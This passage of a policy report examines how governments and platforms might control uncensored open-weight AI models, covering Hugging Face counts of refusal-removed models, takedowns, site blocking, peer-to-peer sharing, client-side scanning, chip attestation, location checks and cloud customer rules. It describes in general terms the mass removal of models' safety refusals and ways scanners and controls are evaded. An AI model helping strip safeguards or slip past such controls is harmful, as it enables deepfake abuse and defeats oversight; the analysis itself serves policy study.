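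For language models, the best recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026). The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms associated with removed refusals, reviewed everything published by 15 prolific uploaders, and had GPT-5 classify the resulting 17,727 repositories. It kept 12,360, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 were original altered models, 8,164 were quantized copies, and the rest were merged models and training datasets. Together they make up about 0.4% of the models on the site. Nobody checked GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, and a keyword search misses altered models that aren't labelled as altered.

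Other counts differ because they use different criteria. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, but that figure includes only models with one of three tags. Growth in production is easier to see within 10a Labs' own data. Uploaders published about 89 new altered models a month until late 2025, when a new tool reduced the work to one command, and about 338 a month afterwards. About 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to fit on an ordinary laptop after quantization.

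*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also found the "Not For All Audiences" tag on 16.5% of the uncensored models it studied, and treats this as the share that Hugging Face had flagged for breaking its policy. The true share may be lower. According to Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, the tag can go in a repository's own description data, so some uploaders probably added it themselves.

### Tools that run on the platform's own servers

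Hugging Face also lets people run models on its servers, through web pages called Spaces. Visitors can use a model there without downloading it or owning a powerful computer. The company has the same control over models run this way as the maker of a closed model has over its own.

Hugging Face seems to have used little of that control. In June 2026 AI Forensics, a nonprofit, tested the most popular image-editing Spaces with a computer-generated picture of a woman and a request to show her topless. Seven of the nine leading models complied, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reports that only 3% of the Spaces the group audited showed any sign of checking their output. About 73% of the user requests it monitored were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or sexualise a person.

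Officials responded within days. The European Commission said it was examining the findings, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026). In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face a letter asking what review a tool went through before the public could use it (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

### What removals left behind

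Civitai carried out the largest documented removal. In May 2025 it announced a ban on models of real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported. The site gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save as many as they could. By July they had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

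Hugging Face's rules already forbade such models, but Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that they were still up more than a week after that report. The company later removed some of the tools that journalists had identified. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that in June 2026 the site still hosted many others, including more than a dozen from one user for making fake nudes of political figures. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still had accounts.

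The ban reduced what the public could find. Civitai had at least 34,439 celebrity models five months before the ban, so the archive of 5,000 was roughly a seventh of that number. Nobody knows how many of the others remain on private disks.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained very popular after Runway, the company that had published it on Hugging Face, deleted the model's page there in August 2024. Programs set to fetch the model from that page stopped working until someone changed the address. But other people had the weights, and a copy went up on the same site under a different account. When Hawkins and colleagues did their study a few months later, the model was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

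Quantized copies make altered language models similarly durable. One account in 10a Labs' data had published 936 of them, 11% of the total, and later disappeared from Hugging Face along with all its models. 10a Labs does not say whether the platform or the owner removed the account. Other accounts continued to circulate copies of the models.

Copying on this scale makes complete removal unlikely if moderators look for models one page at a time. The most copied producer in the data had 192 original models, which others had repackaged about 1,800 times. That makes about ten repositories for each model, counting the original. If moderators found each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest, the chance of finding all ten would be

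0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

At least one copy would survive about two times in three. A search by fingerprint should do better, because it usually recognises quantized copies too. But it would have to run on every site that hosts copies, and 10a Labs found copies on the model library Ollama as well as on Hugging Face.

A platform could instead act against the accounts that do most of the copying. More than 1,000 people and groups produce altered models, and 61% of them have published only one, but three accounts made 52% of the quantized copies. However, at least one of the three is mostly a general conversion service. Closing it would remove more than 26,000 models, only 6% of which are uncensored.

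### How much convenience matters

A determined person can find a copy of almost any popular model, so the effect of removal depends on how many people are less determined. 10a Labs has indirect evidence that many are. It identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. Developers created about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

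That growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the surge in new altered models. The change coincided with improvements to Ollama, which lets a developer install a model with a single command, but those improvements may not have caused it, because use of AI was growing everywhere in those months. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. Of all the applications, 30% use one family of models that is available by default in Ollama's library. The pattern suggests that most developers take whichever model is easiest to install, so removing a model from the easiest places to get it would probably deter many of them from using it.

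Businesses are easier to influence than hobbyists because they need payment services, servers and a public name. Civitai changed its rules partly under pressure from payment processors, after hosting the models for more than two years. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to uncensored models alongside mainstream ones, could face similar pressure. But Venice also commissioned a model that volunteers then repackaged 73 times on Hugging Face, and those copies don't depend on the company's survival.

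### Blocking a site

A government that cannot persuade a platform to remove a model can order internet providers to block the platform. Providers can refuse to translate the site's name into the numerical address that computers use to reach it, or discard traffic to that address. They can also read the site's name in the opening message of a connection, where it is usually visible, and cut the connection.

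All of these methods are blunt. A provider can tell that a customer is visiting Hugging Face, but encryption hides which of its 3 million models the customer wants. To stop one download from an uncooperative site, the provider has to block the whole site. Blocking a numerical address can also affect unrelated websites, because many share addresses. Customers can still reach a blocked site by sending their traffic through a server in another country, unless the government also blocks the services that let them do this.

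China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023. The company confirmed the block and called it "regrettable", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*. The block prevents ordinary direct visits from inside the country, but Chinese developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot still publish models on the site. By the second quarter of 2025, 55% of the new uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted were based on Chinese models. People in China can also download models from domestic platforms such as ModelScope. The block has therefore given China's government more say over where its citizens get models, without cutting them off from open models.

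### Peer-to-peer copies

Blocking and removal both require a particular site to act against, and peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent have none. The software splits a file into pieces and computes a hash for each. Someone who wants the file needs only a short identifier, which the software uses to find other people who have some of the pieces. It downloads different pieces from different people and checks each against its hash, while sharing the ones it already has, so every downloader becomes a source. The file remains available as long as the people connected have all the pieces between them.

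In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, and GitHub removed a program that helped people download the weights. This made the weights harder to find on ordinary websites, but the people sharing them over BitTorrent had no common host that Meta could ask to delete the file.

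Authorities can still act against websites that list the links, or against individual participants, who can generally see one another's network addresses. Sharing also stops if people lose interest, which is more likely with very large files. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, a 4 GB model takes a little over five minutes to download, and the 1.56 TB file for Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours. An internet provider might notice a transfer that large, but could not tell from the volume alone what it contained. Once the download finishes, removing or blocking the model online does not affect that copy.

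## Scanning private computers for prohibited models

Sokhansanj (2025) notes in *Local AI Governance* that once a model is on someone's disk, nobody can monitor it from outside without hacking into the machine. The alternative is client-side scanning, in which a program on the user's device checks files against a list or classifier and reports matches. The closest real cases concern images of child sexual abuse and designs for 3D-printed guns.

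### How a scan would work

A scanner for AI models would work in five steps.

1. An authority draws up a list of prohibited models and sends their hashes or fingerprints to every computer. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so a list of a million files would need only 32 MB.
2. A program on the computer checks the files there against the list. A modern laptop can hash a 4 GB model in well under a minute, and the program has to repeat this only when the file changes.
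3. If a file matches, the program reports it to a server, along with something that identifies the computer or its owner.
4. A person reviews the report to rule out a mistake.
5. Someone acts on it. The company running the scanner could delete the file or suspend the owner's account, or it could pass the case to the police.

A less intrusive design would stop after the second step. The computer would refuse to open a listed file but would not report it. The authorities would not learn who has the model, and there would be no reviewer to notice when the computer blocked a harmless file.

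### Apple's plan for photographs

Apple announced the best-documented scanning design in August 2021. Each iPhone would check the photographs its owner stored in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse.

TidBITS's *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that an exact hash would miss a picture whose format, size or colour had changed. Apple instead built NeuralHash, a machine-learning program meant to give the same code to pictures that look nearly identical. The codes on the list came from a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Apple scrambled them with a secret that stayed on its own servers, so iPhone owners could not read the list.

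The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to each picture, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*. The voucher would hold the match result and a reduced copy of the picture. The owner could not see the result, and Apple could read the vouchers only after an account passed a certain number of matches. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, put that number at 30, according to a reader's comment in TidBITS Talk's *FAQ about Apple's Expanded Protections for Children*.

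Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes the cryptography as a threshold version of private set intersection, a way to find what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. The threshold depends on splitting a key into shares. In the standard method, the key k is the starting value of a secret curve:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₂₉x²⁹

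The other coefficients are random numbers, and each matching picture gives one point on the curve. Thirty points are enough to work out the whole curve, including k. With only 29 points, every possible value of k is still equally likely, so 29 matches would not help Apple open anything.

The threshold also protects against accidental matches. Suppose NeuralHash wrongly matches one innocent photograph in a million, and someone stores 10,000 innocent photographs. The chance of at least one false match is about 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of two or more is about 1 in 20,000, and the chance of 30 is negligible. Apple claimed a false positive rate of one in a trillion, according to *Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance* (2021).

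People can also cause errors deliberately. About two weeks after the announcement, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and published two visibly different pictures with the same code. A malicious person could in principle make many such pictures and send them to somebody innocent. To guard against this, Apple planned for its servers to check flagged pictures with a second, independent hash before an employee looked at them, according to an Apple document quoted by the security blog Educated Guesswork.

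*A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection* notes that Apple postponed the system in September 2021. Apple abandoned it in December 2022, according to the blog archive linked by Tsai (2025) in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*. The system never ran on customers' phones, so nobody has tested the one-in-a-trillion figure in ordinary use.

### Why models are harder to match than photographs

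Apple's low error rate depended on waiting for about 30 matches. A scanner for AI models would have to act on a single match, because one copy of a dangerous model is enough to cause harm. Large models are often split into dozens of files, but the files from one model would tend to match or fail together. The closest substitute is to combine evidence from many layers of the same model, as Zhu and colleagues' exact test does.

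Apple's cryptography also required codes that either match or don't, whereas a fingerprint such as SELF gives a distance. Hiding both the list and the result from the computer's owner would therefore require a different and probably slower protocol. Without that secrecy, an owner could keep altering a model until the scanner no longer flagged it.

Human review would be less useful as well. An Apple employee could tell by looking at a reduced copy of a photograph whether the match was wrong, but nobody can check a model by looking at its billions of weights. The scanner could send SELF's 4,096 numbers, about 16 KB, instead of the whole file, and a reviewer could use them to confirm the model's family. But SELF can miss the removal of a model's refusals, so the reviewer might still be unable to tell a prohibited version from a permitted one.

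Finally, Apple planned to check only pictures being uploaded to iCloud. It would not have scanned photographs kept off the service. A downloaded model never has to be uploaded, so a scanner would have to search the disk itself, including files the owner has never shared.

### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when very few of the computers it searches hold a listed model. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 out of 1 billion computers hold one, and the scanner detects 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of the others. It would correctly flag 9,900 computers and raise 999,990 false alarms.

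share of flags that are right = 9,900 ÷ (9,900 + 999,990) ≈ 1%

Reviewing a million flags at ten minutes each would take about 84 people a full year. A government could afford that, but about 99 of every 100 people under review would have done nothing wrong. Reducing the false positive rate to one in a million would leave about 1,000 false alarms, and 91% of the flags would then be correct.

| Computers with a listed model | False positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share that are right |
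|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 9,900 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 9.9 million | 990,000 | 91% |

The last row shows the effect of a more popular model. Most flags are correct even with the less accurate scanner, but the authorities would have to deal with almost 10 million owners and nearly a million false alarms.

These rates are per computer, whereas studies of fingerprints report errors per comparison. Checking a computer with three models against a list of 100 takes 300 comparisons. To keep the rate for that computer at one in a million, the test could make only about one mistake in 300 million comparisons. Li and colleagues' rerun of the next-token test made one mistake in 2,400 comparisons. Computers with no AI model on them would cause few false alarms, but not few enough to make up for a difference that large.

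Exact hashes almost never match the wrong file by accident. If a billion computers held a million files each and the list had a million entries, scanning them all would involve 10^21 comparisons. With about 10^77 possible hashes, the chance of even one accidental match would be around 1 in 10^56. Nearly all errors would be human ones, such as putting the wrong file on the list.

Altering a model file changes its hash. A list could include the hashes of the thousands of quantized copies that 10a Labs found on Hugging Face, but not the hash of a copy that someone made at home and never published. A scanner based on hashes would therefore catch people who download a well-known file and leave it unaltered. That may be most users, if they choose for convenience, as the developers in 10a Labs' data seem to. The scanner would probably miss many of the people a government would most want to find.

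### Who would run the scanner

The makers of operating systems are in the strongest position to scan private computers. Microsoft, Apple and Google supply the systems on most personal computers and phones, and they already update them automatically. An operating system can read any file that its user can open. If the three companies agreed to scan, or a law required them to, a single update from each could bring scanning to most of the world's devices within weeks.

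Antivirus software already scans private computers in a similar way. It downloads an updated list of threats every day, checks files against it, isolates matches and often sends suspicious files to its maker. But owners cooperate with it because they don't want malware. Someone who has chosen to download a prohibited model has a strong reason to remove the scanner or tell it to ignore the file. Scanning would work much better for employers such as banks and hospitals, which own the computers their staff use and can decide what runs on them.

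A state could also write its own scanner and order people to install it. Authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, began doing this in 2017 with a phone app called Jingwang Weishi. It compared the hashes of files on the phone with a list and told the user to delete any that matched, according to a 2018 analysis for the Open Technology Fund. Enforcing such an order requires inspections, because people can choose not to install the app. A state would also need a version for every operating system, and a security flaw in the scanner would put every computer running it at risk.

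The European Union has instead tried to work through service providers. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities obtain orders requiring a messaging service to look for child abuse images and for adults grooming children. The orders could last up to 24 months for images and 12 for grooming, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, and they could apply to services with end-to-end encryption. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt messages on such a service, so in practice the provider would have had to scan messages on those devices.

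That part of the proposal has not survived the negotiations. The European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its position in November 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed dropping compulsory detection orders. Temporary rules allowing voluntary scanning by companies lapsed in April 2026, but the EU restored them in July, and they now run until April 3, 2028. They don't cover end-to-end encrypted messages and rule out client-side scanning, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*. A human must also confirm each suspected case before a company passes it to the authorities.

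The permanent rules were still unsettled in early December 2026. Leaked documents published by Meister (2026) in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* show that negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted content out. By November they were arguing mainly about voluntary scanning of everything else. At least nine governments wanted companies to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known images, only of specific users, and only with prior approval.

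Then a leak on December 1 revealed that Ireland, which now holds the chair, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* reports that the German Bar Association warned this could allow voluntary client-side scanning. More than 600 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter against the plans. The negotiators aim to finish on December 8.

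After more than four years, the EU has not agreed to require scanning on people's devices even for images of child abuse, which are illegal to possess and which people can recognise on sight. AI models would be a harder case on both counts.

### Machines a scanner would miss

A computer that never connects to the internet gets no updates to the list and sends no reports. The scanner could store a match and report it later, but only if the owner eventually connected the machine. Someone can download a model on one computer and carry it to another on a portable drive, so a machine can run a model without ever having been online.

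Without the key, an encrypted file looks like random data, so neither a hash nor a fingerprint can identify a model inside it. Only a scanner built into the operating system could check the file, and only while the owner had it unlocked.

The most serious gap is that owners can replace the operating system. Linux is free, and its source code is public. If a law required every version of Linux to include a scanner, a programmer could remove it, rebuild the system and share the result. The authorities could prosecute people for doing this, but they would have trouble finding the computers involved, which would differ from others mainly in sending no reports. Many old computers would also send no reports, because they no longer receive the updates that would install a scanner.

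These gaps are most useful to skilled and determined people. The owner of an ordinary Windows laptop or an iPhone is unlikely to rebuild its operating system to keep one model.

### Whether memory or power use would give a model away

Running a model puts a heavy load on a computer, and monitoring software could look for that load instead of the model file. To produce each token, the computer must read all the weights in use at that step. If a 4 GB model uses all its weights and writes 20 tokens a second, the computer reads about 80 GB of data a second, close to the limit for many laptops. A program inside the operating system could easily detect this.

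Identifying the cause of the load would be much harder. Games and video editing also fill a graphics chip's memory and keep it busy for hours, and a powerful chip may draw a few hundred watts whether it is running a model or one of these programs. An electricity meter provides even less information, because it measures a whole household and usually reports totals for many minutes at a time, while a model may answer a question in seconds.

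A detector might eventually be able to distinguish AI from games by the timing of its computations. But a dangerous model made by fine-tuning normally has the same number of weights as the harmless model it came from, and it performs the same multiplications in the same order. The two use the same amount of memory and nearly the same power, so this kind of monitoring could at most show that somebody was running a model of a certain size, which is legal and increasingly common.

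Scanning memory would reveal more than scanning the disk. A model's weights are normally unencrypted in memory while it runs, even if the file on the disk is encrypted, so the operating system could fingerprint them then. This would detect some models that encryption hides from a disk scan, but only on computers whose owners had left the scanner in place.

Power use is a more useful signal for the largest models. The eight data-centre chips that Kimi K3 needs draw roughly 10 kilowatts, which would be noticeable in a home but not in a data centre.

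### Printers that refuse to make guns

In 2026 several US states considered laws that would require 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. People can download designs for these parts and print them at home on machines, some of which cost only a few hundred dollars. Under the proposed laws, a printer would have to compare each design with a library of gun parts before printing and reject anything too similar. One engineer likened the idea to a phone app that identifies trees from photographs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026).

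New York passed the first such law in May. It covers machines that cut material away or build objects up in layers, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*. The state must convene a group of experts, who have a year to recommend standards. If they conclude that blocking isn't technically feasible, the state issues no rules until they find that it is. The blocking requirement would not begin before 2029.

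California's governor signed a similar law, AB 2047, on September 26. It takes effect only if ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard showing that the technology is feasible. The state's Department of Justice must start checking for one by July 2027, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026). The department then has up to two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban begins a year after that. Even if the first check found a suitable standard, the ban might not start until mid-2030. If none exists by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

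An earlier version was much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a June draft that set a firm date of December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the blocker to make guns. The draft called for limits on both false positives and missed guns, while acknowledging that no detector could catch everything. The final law does not include the date or the criminal offense.

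Washington's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have required 3D printers to have gun-blocking software that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. It died in March, according to BillTrack50. Colorado made it illegal to print working guns but did not regulate the printers, as Thubron reports in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*.

Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored California's bill, says the technology already exists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, disagrees. Its *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026) argues that the small processor in many printers can't reconstruct an object from the printing instructions and compare it with a library. Those instructions are a list of movements that a program called a slicer, which usually runs on a separate computer, generates from a 3D design. The list for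 one simple rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines.

A manufacturer could then either send every design to an online service for checking or build printers that accept instructions only from an approved slicer. EFF expects many to choose the second option, which would tie owners to one company's software. It also expects the detector to miss prohibited designs that have been slightly changed and to flag toys and film props. The first error is plausible because small changes easily defeat exact hashes. Neither state has yet published test results showing how often either error occurs.

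A personal computer has more than enough power to check a file of weights, so that part of EFF's objection does not apply to AI models. The rest applies more strongly to computers than to printers, because people buy computers to run software from many sources, including software they write themselves. A manufacturer can restrict where a printer gets its instructions without making it useless for printing.

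### Whether a computer can run every program but one

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, made this argument in general form in a 2011 talk, *The Coming War on General Purpose Computation*. An ordinary computer can run any program written for it. Doctorow argued that engineers don't know how to build one that runs every program except the one a government dislikes. The closest they can get, he said, is an ordinary computer with extra software that watches for the forbidden program and overrules the owner. Because the owner would want to remove that software, it has to be hidden or protected, and the law has to punish people who explain how to remove it.

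Rice's theorem, a mathematical result from 1953, supports part of his case. It concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written, and it shows that no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a particular behaviour. A perfect test for whether a program gives the same answers as the prohibited model is therefore impossible. Imperfect tests are still possible, and antivirus software catches a great deal of malware under the same limitation.

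Doctorow's argument fits banknotes less well. Many photocopiers will not copy them, and Adobe's Photoshop has blocked users from opening pictures of them since 2003, yet these products otherwise work normally. The control works tolerably well because central banks put special patterns in their notes for machines to find, and because a forger who alters a note enough to escape detection may end up with something that no longer looks like money. But a model's maker may not have marked it, and a quantized or lightly fine-tuned copy works nearly as well as the original.

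An alternative to listing forbidden programs is to allow only approved ones, as the makers of phones and game consoles do. Hundreds of millions of people accept this. For AI models, the restrictions would have to go much further than an app store's. Approving an inference program would not limit which weights it loads, so every such program would have to check the files it opened. Web browsers and programming tools can run unapproved code, which could include a simple inference program. A strict system would have to restrict these too, which would make the computer useless to programmers, scientists and many students.

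Doctorow's argument therefore holds up well for an owner determined to run a model on a machine they control. It is weaker as an argument against scanning of any kind, because blocking well-known files by default could still deter people who wouldn't bother to get around the block. Stopping the determined owner would take a hardware lock, because an owner can replace any software that runs on the hardware.

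## Controls through chips, data centres and cloud services

Several proposals would put the control in hardware, because an owner can delete a scanner from an operating system but can't easily change a chip's circuits. Chips also suit regulation because people can't copy them the way they copy files. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a handful of companies dominate the supply, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules for those chips would affect little else in computing, but they would also leave out nearly every home computer.

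### How a chip proves what software it runs

An attestation is a chip's signed statement of what software it is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how a chip produces one.

1. When the chip powers on, it runs a short program from read-only memory, which the owner cannot change.
2. That program computes a hash of the next piece of software before starting it. The process continues through the operating system and can extend to the application.
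3. The chip adds each hash to a running record.
4. The chip signs the record with a key that traces back to a secret fused into the chip, and the manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. An inspector elsewhere checks the signature and compares the record with the value that approved software would give.

The record in step 3 usually works like this, where H is a cryptographic hash function:

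new record = H(old record followed by the hash of the next piece)

Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so changing any piece changes the final result.

Attestation only reports what software is running. To block software, a chip needs a further check, usually called secure boot, which lets a program start only if an approved party has signed it. Phones and game consoles already do this. The check could be extended to AI models by allowing only an approved inference program to run. That program would hash each file of weights and refuse to load any that was not on a list of permitted models.

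Unlike a list of prohibited hashes, a list of permitted ones would block altered copies of a model automatically. But it would also block every harmless fine-tuned model until someone approved it, and the chip would have to block any other program that could run the model. This remains a proposal for general-purpose AI chips.

Companies already sell related hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a chip that isolates a program and can attest to which program it is running. The chip encrypts the program's memory with a key that no software can read, so even the company operating the machine sees only scrambled data. Intel's early version, SGX, protected one application at a time. Newer designs from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can run ordinary software without rewriting it. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, has a similar mode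 and can encrypt its connection to the main processor.

Apple, Google and WhatsApp use trusted execution environments (TEEs) to show customers that the companies cannot read data sent to their AI services. Gloria Z hopes regulators can build on this commercial demand, though whether such hardware can reconcile monitoring with privacy is disputed. She notes that an attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether it behaves well, so someone still has to inspect the code. She adds that the largest models need more memory than one TEE has. She considers the biggest problem to be that an inspector has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as described.

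Private computers pose a more basic difficulty, because a government cannot refuse anything to a home computer that never contacts it, whereas a customer can refuse to send data to a server that does not provide an attestation. Most recent Windows computers contain a security chip that records the startup software in much the same way, but their owners can usually switch off the signature check and install another operating system.

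### Checking where a chip is

Location checks use the same signed identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method, in which a trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

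Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 km, or within 750 km even if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. A reply through fibre from Shenzhen, in southern China, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little about the chip's location, because a busy network also causes delays. The signature prevents a different computer near the server from replying in the chip's place. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

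Nvidia introduced its own system, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. The company confirmed then that the system could identify which country a chip was in, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The system uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

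On November 30, 2026, Nvidia began requiring its Fleet Intelligence system at "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The system covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia ships millions of such chips a year, so most are still not covered. The company also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not said what would happen to a customer that refused to comply.

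US law may soon go further. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a location or inventory check for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion. Infobae reports that the check could be made through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips, and that signals are the hardest to evade.

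The chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

A House committee approved the Chip Security Act that same month, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the final text. Congress had not yet passed the defence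 bill, so the Act was close to becoming law but not in force.

The Act would help find smuggled chips, but according to Infobae it would not let anyone switch them off. It also would not reveal what a chip was running, so a chip in an approved data centre would pass the check even if it was running a prohibited model.

### Licences that expire

O'Gara and colleagues describe a stronger proposal, called offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. The manufacturer would build each chip to verify the licensing authority's signature. Each licence the authority signed would cover one chip for a set period or number of operations, and the chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out.

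With a limit on operations, the chip does not need a trustworthy clock. For example, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need a licence for about 2.6 × 10^21 operations to run at full speed for 30 days. Someone could deliver the licence on a portable drive, so the chip would never have to go online.

This would give a government power over chips it had lost track of, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence expired. But the chip's count of operations would not show what they were for, so the authority would need other evidence that an owner was running a prohibited model before refusing to renew the licence. The signing key would also be an attractive target, since anyone who stole it could license every chip in the scheme.

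O'Gara and colleagues also discuss limiting how many chips can work together. Chips would encrypt the data they exchange and communicate only with approved partners. This would hinder a large training run but not the use of a finished model on a small server. They regard protection against physical tampering as essential for all such schemes, and say it needs more research if the opponent may be a state. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

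| Mechanism | What exists in December 2026 | What is a proposal | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation and TEEs | Commercial services that prove which software handles customers' data | Chips that refuse unapproved models | Server processors from Intel and AMD, and Nvidia data-centre chips such as the H100 |
| Location checks | Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for neoclouds outside the US | A legal requirement under the Chip Security Act | Nvidia data-centre chips now; advanced AI chips sent abroad under the Act |
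| Expiring licences | Designs and research | Foster's planned bill | New advanced AI chips |

### Chips already sold and gaming cards

New hardware rules do little about chips that people already own. O'Gara and colleagues note that software updates could add some controls to chips that already have secure boot or a trusted execution environment (TEE). This could work in a data centre whose operator cooperates, but an owner who dislikes the update might not install it, and no update can add a secret key to the circuits of an older chip.

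Some of these chips are also hard to find. Transformer reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold restricted H100s, and that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in the article, says smuggled shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

Consumer hardware is a larger gap. Smaller open models run on ordinary laptops, as the Gemma 4 tests on a MacBook showed, and gaming cards can run them faster. According to O'Gara and colleagues, customers have bought gaming cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI, which broke Nvidia's terms of service. To close this gap, governments would have to require controls in nearly every laptop, phone and graphics card, including those from Apple, AMD and Intel.

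Even then, a rule for new consumer chips would take a long time to have much effect, because old machines would stay in use for years. If, for illustration, owners retired 10% of existing computers each year, 59% would still be in use after five years and 35% after ten. O'Gara and colleagues do not recommend such a rule. They would concentrate on the few companies that train the most advanced models, which they consider more feasible and more desirable than regulating everyone who uses AI hardware.

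### Checking who rents the chips

People who want to run the largest open models usually have to rent a server, so the cloud company can find out who they are. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes proposals to adapt banks' "know your customer" rules for cloud companies, which would verify customers' identities and record how much computing power they used. The companies could also refuse service or alert the authorities.

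The United States adopted a limited version of this on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to chips. US export rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop them from getting around the restrictions this way. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

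A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from certain countries. The restriction applies to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

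1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This agrees with the figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

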